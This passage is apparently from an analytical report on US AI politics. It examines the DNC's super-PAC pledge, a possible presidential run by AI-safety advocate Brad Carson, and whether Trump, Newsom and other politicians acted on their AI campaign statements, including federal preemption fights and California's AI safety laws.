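The rules call for "a uniform denunciation statement" and also cover spending before a candidate enters the race, according to Common Dreams' *'Expand Those Restrictions,' Says Sanders*. The DNC will post complaints and denunciations on a public tracker.

Mother Jones' *The DNC’s new super-PAC pledge has no teeth, and everyone knows it* (2026) quotes campaign advisers complaining that the DNC's rule is "without real teeth". Truthout's *DNC Mandates 2028 Presidential Hopefuls Reject Dark Money for Debate Eligibility* reports that the DNC concedes on its website that it "does not have the legal authority to ban super PACs". A candidate has to denounce each group only once, and the group can then keep buying ads. Still, a place in the debates matters a great deal to a little-known candidate, and the tracker would show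 voters which groups are paying to support which candidates.

The exemptions matter more for AI. The rule does not cover ads bought by corporations, so OpenAI or Anthropic could advertise under its own name. It also exempts text messages, canvassing and robocalls like the one Steve Kramer used for the fake Biden message in 2024. Ads that deal only with a policy issue are exempt too, according to Libnanews. An AI group could therefore spend freely on ads about superintelligence or state laws if it named no Democratic candidate. If the rule works as written, it may push AI groups toward ads that discuss AI.

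The pledge is also narrower than what the primary voters in Hart's poll wanted. Hart asked them about the candidate's campaign money, but the pledge mainly concerns ads by outside groups. A candidate could apparently keep the pledge and still accept donations from AI executives.

### A candidate for AI safety

Carson, the co-founder of Public First Action, was likely to run for president but had made no final decision, according to two people familiar with his plans cited in McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. He is a moderate Democrat from Oklahoma who served two terms in the House, lost a Senate race in 2004 and later became undersecretary of the Army. He also served in Iraq.

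Large donors to AI safety groups are urging Carson to run. Many of them are effective altruists, members of a movement that uses research to find the most effective ways of helping others. They expect AI to become the country's most important political issue, which they think would favor a candidate who has worked on it for years. Some early AI researchers in the movement became wealthy, and Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could make more of them rich. One of McHugh's sources said Carson was probably the best placed to "harness the resources that are there".

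Carson can also connect near-term harms to the risk of losing control of AI better than most of the contenders. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), he argues that bias, harm to children, and students' dependence on chatbots weaken democratic institutions, which makes it harder for society to deal with AI that escapes control. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and it gives voters who care only about near-term harms a reason to care about loss of control.

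His weaknesses are serious:

- Few voters know him. He left Congress in 2005 and has not worked in government since 2016. One person who knows his plans called the run a "keyhole shot".
- His network spent millions of dollars on Republicans in the midterms, which Democratic rivals would surely mention in a debate.
- He opposes overriding state AI laws now, but has said that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. Most primary voters in Hart's poll wanted states to keep their power.
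- The DNC's pledge would apply to him. If Public First Action ran ads for him, he would have to denounce the group he helped to found or stay out of the debates.

Even if he lost, he might be useful to his backers by getting other candidates to answer questions about AI in debates. To do that, he has to get on the debate stage. Will Hurd, who had a plan to require permits for AI, never did in 2023.

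### Why safety advocates focus on the primaries

*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd 2026) argues that advocates should concentrate on the next presidential nominations. Herd expects both nominees to sound cautious about AI in the general election, because the public dislikes it, so voters would learn little from what they say then. The real choice between candidates who are worried and those who only sound worried would come in the primaries, when neither party will have an incumbent president running. He also thinks a president could slow AI development without waiting for Congress, and that the most careful forecasts put the critical years in the 2029–2033 term. He concludes that advocates should spend the time until the end of 2027 finding suitable candidates or persuading existing ones.

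Several readers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that AI ranks too low among voters' concerns to decide many primary votes, and that politicians have learned to ignore groups who each think their own issue is the most important. Herd conceded that his case depends on voters coming to care more about AI, but replied that opinion can change very quickly, as it did just before the COVID lockdowns, and that AI could affect what candidates say and whom they hire without becoming the top issue. Another reader pointed out that prediction markets gave at least an 80 percent chance that one of 10 to 20 leading contenders would become the next president. That is a strong argument against relying only on Carson, but it supports Herd's other suggestion, persuading the front-runners while they are still forming their views.

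Herd's argument is weakest on whether candidates are sincere. Candidates have reason to sound worried in a primary too, especially if rich donors care about AI, and Dean Phillips faced suspicion in 2024 that he was doing so to please donors. Advocates would learn more from candidates' commitments than from their expressions of concern.

### Does money from an AI company spoil the message?

Critics say that a warning paid for by an AI company is compromised. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike. It estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters, who also have a stake in the rules. On this view, one company's support for stricter rules matters little, because the company is still helping to choose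 the people who will write them. Vance's "Trojan horse" remark gives opponents of regulation a way to use the same suspicion.

Anthropic said that Public First Action must use the company's $40 million for public education and policy work, and may not use it to influence any candidate's election. If the group has followed these terms, the $24.3 million it sent to its three super PACs, including $1 million for one that supports both parties, came from other donors, and the public cannot find out who all of them are.

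The restriction is also less of a barrier than it sounds. Under tax rules, a nonprofit of this type may work on elections as long as that is not its primary activity. Suppose that these two sums were all it spent. Election work would then make up

24.3 ÷ (24.3 + 40) ≈ 38 percent

of the total, which is probably acceptable. Without Anthropic's money, it would make up all of it. So a gift that never pays for an ad can still make room for ads.

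Supporters have a better reply: refusing the money would leave the other side unopposed. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that groups focused on AI safety were far behind the industry in fundraising. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that relies on technology workers, had nearly $400,000, compared with Leading the Future's $31 million. The rules that Public First Action supports would also bind Anthropic, so Anthropic's money is not buying an exemption, but it could still buy rules that Anthropic finds easier to follow than its rivals do.

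Voters may never hear these distinctions. Politico polling cited by McHugh found that Americans don't notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, and that more of them think Amodei is a Republican than a Democrat. Carson would have to explain the difference during a campaign while relying partly on people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's success. He could best answer the suspicion by supporting a specific rule that Anthropic opposes.

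## Did candidates do what they said about AI?

Donald Trump made one specific promise about AI, to cancel President Biden's executive order on it, and he did so within hours of taking office in January 2025. Most other campaign statements about AI are harder to check, because the speaker was vague, lost the election or needed Congress to act.

### What replaced the Biden order

Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025. It was the 59th entry, paragraph (ggg), in the repealing order's list, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the repeal as a campaign promise kept.

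The Republican platform had also promised to replace Biden's order with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Three days after revoking that order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance", as far as the law allowed. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The new order repeats the platform's phrase "human flourishing" and calls for AI free of "ideological bias", but it places no duty on any AI company.

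Trump's other day-one promise was to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, and what he did matched it only loosely. On his first day he ordered federal officials not to abridge citizens' speech unconstitutionally. That covers censorship by AI or any other means, but it does not cover social media companies.

The repeal was easy partly because the Biden administration had not finalized two rules. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule on reports about advanced models and computing clusters, but according to Baker McKenzie's *United States* it had not issued a final version when Trump took office. ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* notes that a second rule, which would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on American computers, was also not final. If the rules had been final, Trump's officials would probably have had to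 give public notice and take comments before removing them, and opponents could have sued. Biden had fifteen months to finalize them, but when he left office Trump could still end the duty that mattered most for catastrophic risk by signing an order.

Some of what Biden and Kamala Harris set up did survive:

- **Model testing.** The administration kept the AI Safety Institute that Harris had announced in London, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it was signing voluntary agreements to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).
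- **Government use of AI.** Trump's budget office replaced Biden's two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The new versions keep extra checks on uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.
- **Data centers.** Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure lasted until 23 July, when Trump replaced it with one that speeds up permits.

The compulsory reports ended. Harris said in 2023 that companies' voluntary promises were a first step toward a law, but Congress passed no such law while she was in office. She lost the 2024 election, so nobody can know whether she would have kept her campaign pledges, such as making the national AI research program permanent.

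### "Something has to be done"

In February 2024 Trump said something had to be done quickly about AI fakes. The closest he came was signing the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove an image after a victim asks. It addresses some of the worst deepfakes but doesn't cover the ones he had described, a false product endorsement and a false announcement of a nuclear launch.

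Trump acted on the most powerful models in June 2026, 28 months after the warning, because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from the public. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch him sign an order on such models, then cancelled the ceremony overnight. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had pressed him to drop the order, and Sacks reportedly called the draft what "doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

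Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, inviting companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) describes the 30-day limit as a compromise, since the first draft allowed up to 90 days and the companies wanted 14. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

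The June order lets officials test what a model can do. This is a better measure of danger than the amount of computation, which Biden's order used, and officials learn more from trying a model than from reading a company's report. But Biden's reports were compulsory and also covered biological weapons and loss of control. The June order concerns hacking, companies can decline to take part, and its text rules out any mandatory license. In August officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the process. The title of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, sums up the main complaint. A secret rulebook that the largest firms have discussed with officials is close to what J.D. Vance says he fears from regulation.

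Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) calls the order a notable evolution in the administration's stance. But the order was a response to one model, and nothing Trump said in 2024 suggested he would issue it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four steps:

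1. Monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

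The steps are sensible, and the first responds directly to the July attack on Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the steps resemble a bill in Congress and recent state laws. The accord differs in its enforcement. Each company chooses its own auditor, there is no common testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, and a company that ignores a bad audit breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signers acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" (reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

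According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks earlier, he had found it suspicious that the same companies were asking for regulation. These positions are consistent if he thinks the companies are most dangerous when they write laws, since the accord is not a law. But the accord does let companies he distrusts check their own work and meet regularly to set the standards.

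On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal policy. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Vance is a member. The Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, cites officials who expect the Force to leave managing risk mainly to industry. Under its charter, the Force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response using existing powers.

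Clayton had already rejected a pause, and he argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compares his task to the early days of aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety. The comparison supports his critics' case, because the government did that by licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement. It assigned the study of AI's risks to a council led by Sacks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Sacks may run a fair study, but four months earlier he had opposed even a voluntary order.

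### Preemption: a policy without a promise

The administration has worked hardest to override state AI laws, a goal that neither Trump's Iowa pledge nor the 2024 platform mentioned. Supporters of overriding them have some basis for complaining about a patchwork of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

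Congress has repeatedly refused to preempt state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz proposed using the 2025 budget bill to ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years and to withhold federal money from those that disobeyed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the proposal. A second attempt failed at the end of the year, and in March 2026 Republicans tried to attach preemption to bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

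Trump did not wait for Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order he signed on 11 December 2025 puts pressure on states in other ways. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told:

- the attorney general to set up a task force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and to withhold part of a federal broadband fund from the states that have them;
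- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws;
- his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The draft law could not override state rules on child safety or data centers. Governor Ron DeSantis had raised those two subjects when he attacked preemption a few weeks earlier, so the exemption may have been a concession to Republicans like him. But it applies only to the proposed law, and the task force can still sue over state rules on either subject.

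By May 2026 the task force existed, but the work at Commerce and both commissions had stalled. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law overrides measures like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC denies the FTC has the power to override state AI laws. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024, so federal pressure was probably not the only reason for the change.

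The most serious bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. After Democrats won the midterms, Trahan proposed that the bill override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not agreed, and after a year of effort the preemption campaign has not produced a law.

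### Newsom: one veto and three signatures

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024, then signed one in 2025 and two more in 2026. He may have changed his mind, or the later bills may have been different enough that he could sign them without changing his position.

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order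 Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reports that the veto followed fierce industry opposition.

Newsom said he objected to the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He promised to work with the legislature on a replacement and asked a group of experts for advice.

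Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he had criticized, but its main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law leaves out the earlier bill's strongest requirements, which would have made developers hire an auditor and build a shutdown switch, and forbidden them to release a dangerous model.

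The penalties changed too. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent danger could cost 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training. For a model that took $200 million of computing, that is

$200 million × 0.10 = $20 million,

compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The 2025 signature therefore looks like support for a different bill. Newsom's actions fit a preference for making companies disclose risks over making them liable for them, whatever he wrote about small models.

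The 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outsiders who check AI companies. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and an early version offered certified companies some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a register where AI auditors would enroll and people could report auditors' misconduct. Crowell & Moring describe the result as a process for validating auditors, and mention only Illinois as a state that requires safety audits. If that is right, California now decides who is fit to audit AI companies but doesn't require the companies to hire auditors.

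Newsom's views seem to have changed since then. On 18 September 2026 he ordered officials to speed up the two new laws and to explore a kill switch for the most advanced models, which SB 1047 would have required. Dangerous incidents that summer and his likely presidential campaign both gave him reason to reconsider. He leaves office in early January 2027, before the legislature can send him a bill requiring audits and a kill switch, so his successor will decide whether California adopts much of what he vetoed.

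### Congress and the other governors

Votes in Congress are weaker evidence of individual senators' views than they seem. Every Democratic senator who might run in 2028 voted to remove the ban on state AI laws, but so did Cruz, who had proposed the ban. His side had already lost by then, and that September he said the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). A year later he called AI a catastrophic risk.

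Bills are better evidence of whether candidates followed through, though few get far. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senator Ruben Gallego's request for a select committee on AI faces opposition from Democrats who are about to lead existing committees. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them.

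The table grades each statement as a remark, a position or a commitment and sets it beside what the speaker did.

| Person | Statement | Grade | Act in office | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Cancel the Biden order on day one (2023) | Commitment | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Yes |
| Trump | Ban the use of AI to censor speech (2023) | Position | Barred censorship by federal officials, without singling out AI | Partly |
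| Trump | Something must be done about fakes, quickly (2024) | Remark | Signed a law on intimate images in May 2025 | Partly |
| Trump | Take the lead over China (2024) | Position | Sped up data center permits, but approved chip sales to China | Mixed |
| Harris | Voluntary promises should lead to a law (2023) | Position | Congress passed none before she left office | No |
| Vance | Companies' requests for rules feel like a "Trojan horse" (2026) | Remark | Backed an accord under which companies police themselves | Doubtful |
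| Newsom | Work on a replacement for SB 1047 (2024) | Position | Signed SB 53 in 2025 | Yes |
| JB Pritzker | Immediate action on AI's threat to humanity (2026) | Position | Had signed an audit law two months earlier | Yes |
| DeSantis | States must be free to protect children and residents (2025) | Position | Asked Florida's legislature for laws on chatbots and data centers | Yes, as a proposal |
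| Josh Hawley | Federal tests before release of advanced AI (2025) | Commitment | Introduced a bill with a Democrat | Yes, as a bill |
| Cruz | AI is a catastrophic risk (2026) | Remark | Had proposed the ten-year ban; says he is working on a safety bill | Not yet |
| Ro Khanna | A ban on self-improving AI and a federal agency (2026) | Position | Co-sponsored Bernie Sanders's bill, which includes an agency | Largely |
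| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Did not endorse a halt when asked (August 2026) | None | Co-sponsored a pause in September | Went further |

Hawley's and Khanna's rows are easier to fill than Trump's because a member of Congress can match a statement by sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill. Pete Buttigieg has no row because he holds no office.

### Cheap talk or a guide to action?

Campaign statements about AI bind nobody, which may explain why Trump's warning about fakes led to little action on the fakes he had in mind. It may also explain many of the alarmed statements of September 2026. It does not explain why Trump repealed the Biden order so quickly, or why Pritzker signed an audit law before there was much political reward for it. Even nonbinding statements can show a candidate's general direction. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* describes Trump's hands-off approach, which aims to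 beat China, as basically what he had promised in 2024.

The rival view is that specific pledges predict action. Political scientists who compare party promises with later policy generally find that governments keep more of them than voters assume, and the repeal is a clear example. But one kept pledge is thin evidence. Suppose that presidents keep 80 percent of specific pledges if this view is right and 50 percent if it is wrong, and that someone thinks the two equally likely. After seeing one kept pledge, the chance that the view is right is

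0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62 percent.

Trump's repeal of Biden's AI executive order was unusually easy to carry out, because it needed no votes in Congress and no money, and his donors liked it. Campaign promises also don't explain some of his most important acts on AI. He had not pledged during the campaign to override state laws or to ask for early access to frontier models.

Whether candidates did what they said about AI may have depended as much on their power to act as on how precise their promises were. Trump, Newsom and Pritzker could each take some action with a signature, while Hawley's proposals could be just as specific and still need 60 votes in the Senate. Among the 2028 proposals, Buttigieg's nuclear-style regulator, Khanna's criminal penalties and Sanders's ban would all need a law. Biden made reports compulsory without Congress, so a new president could restore that requirement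 on the first day, and a successor could cancel it just as quickly.
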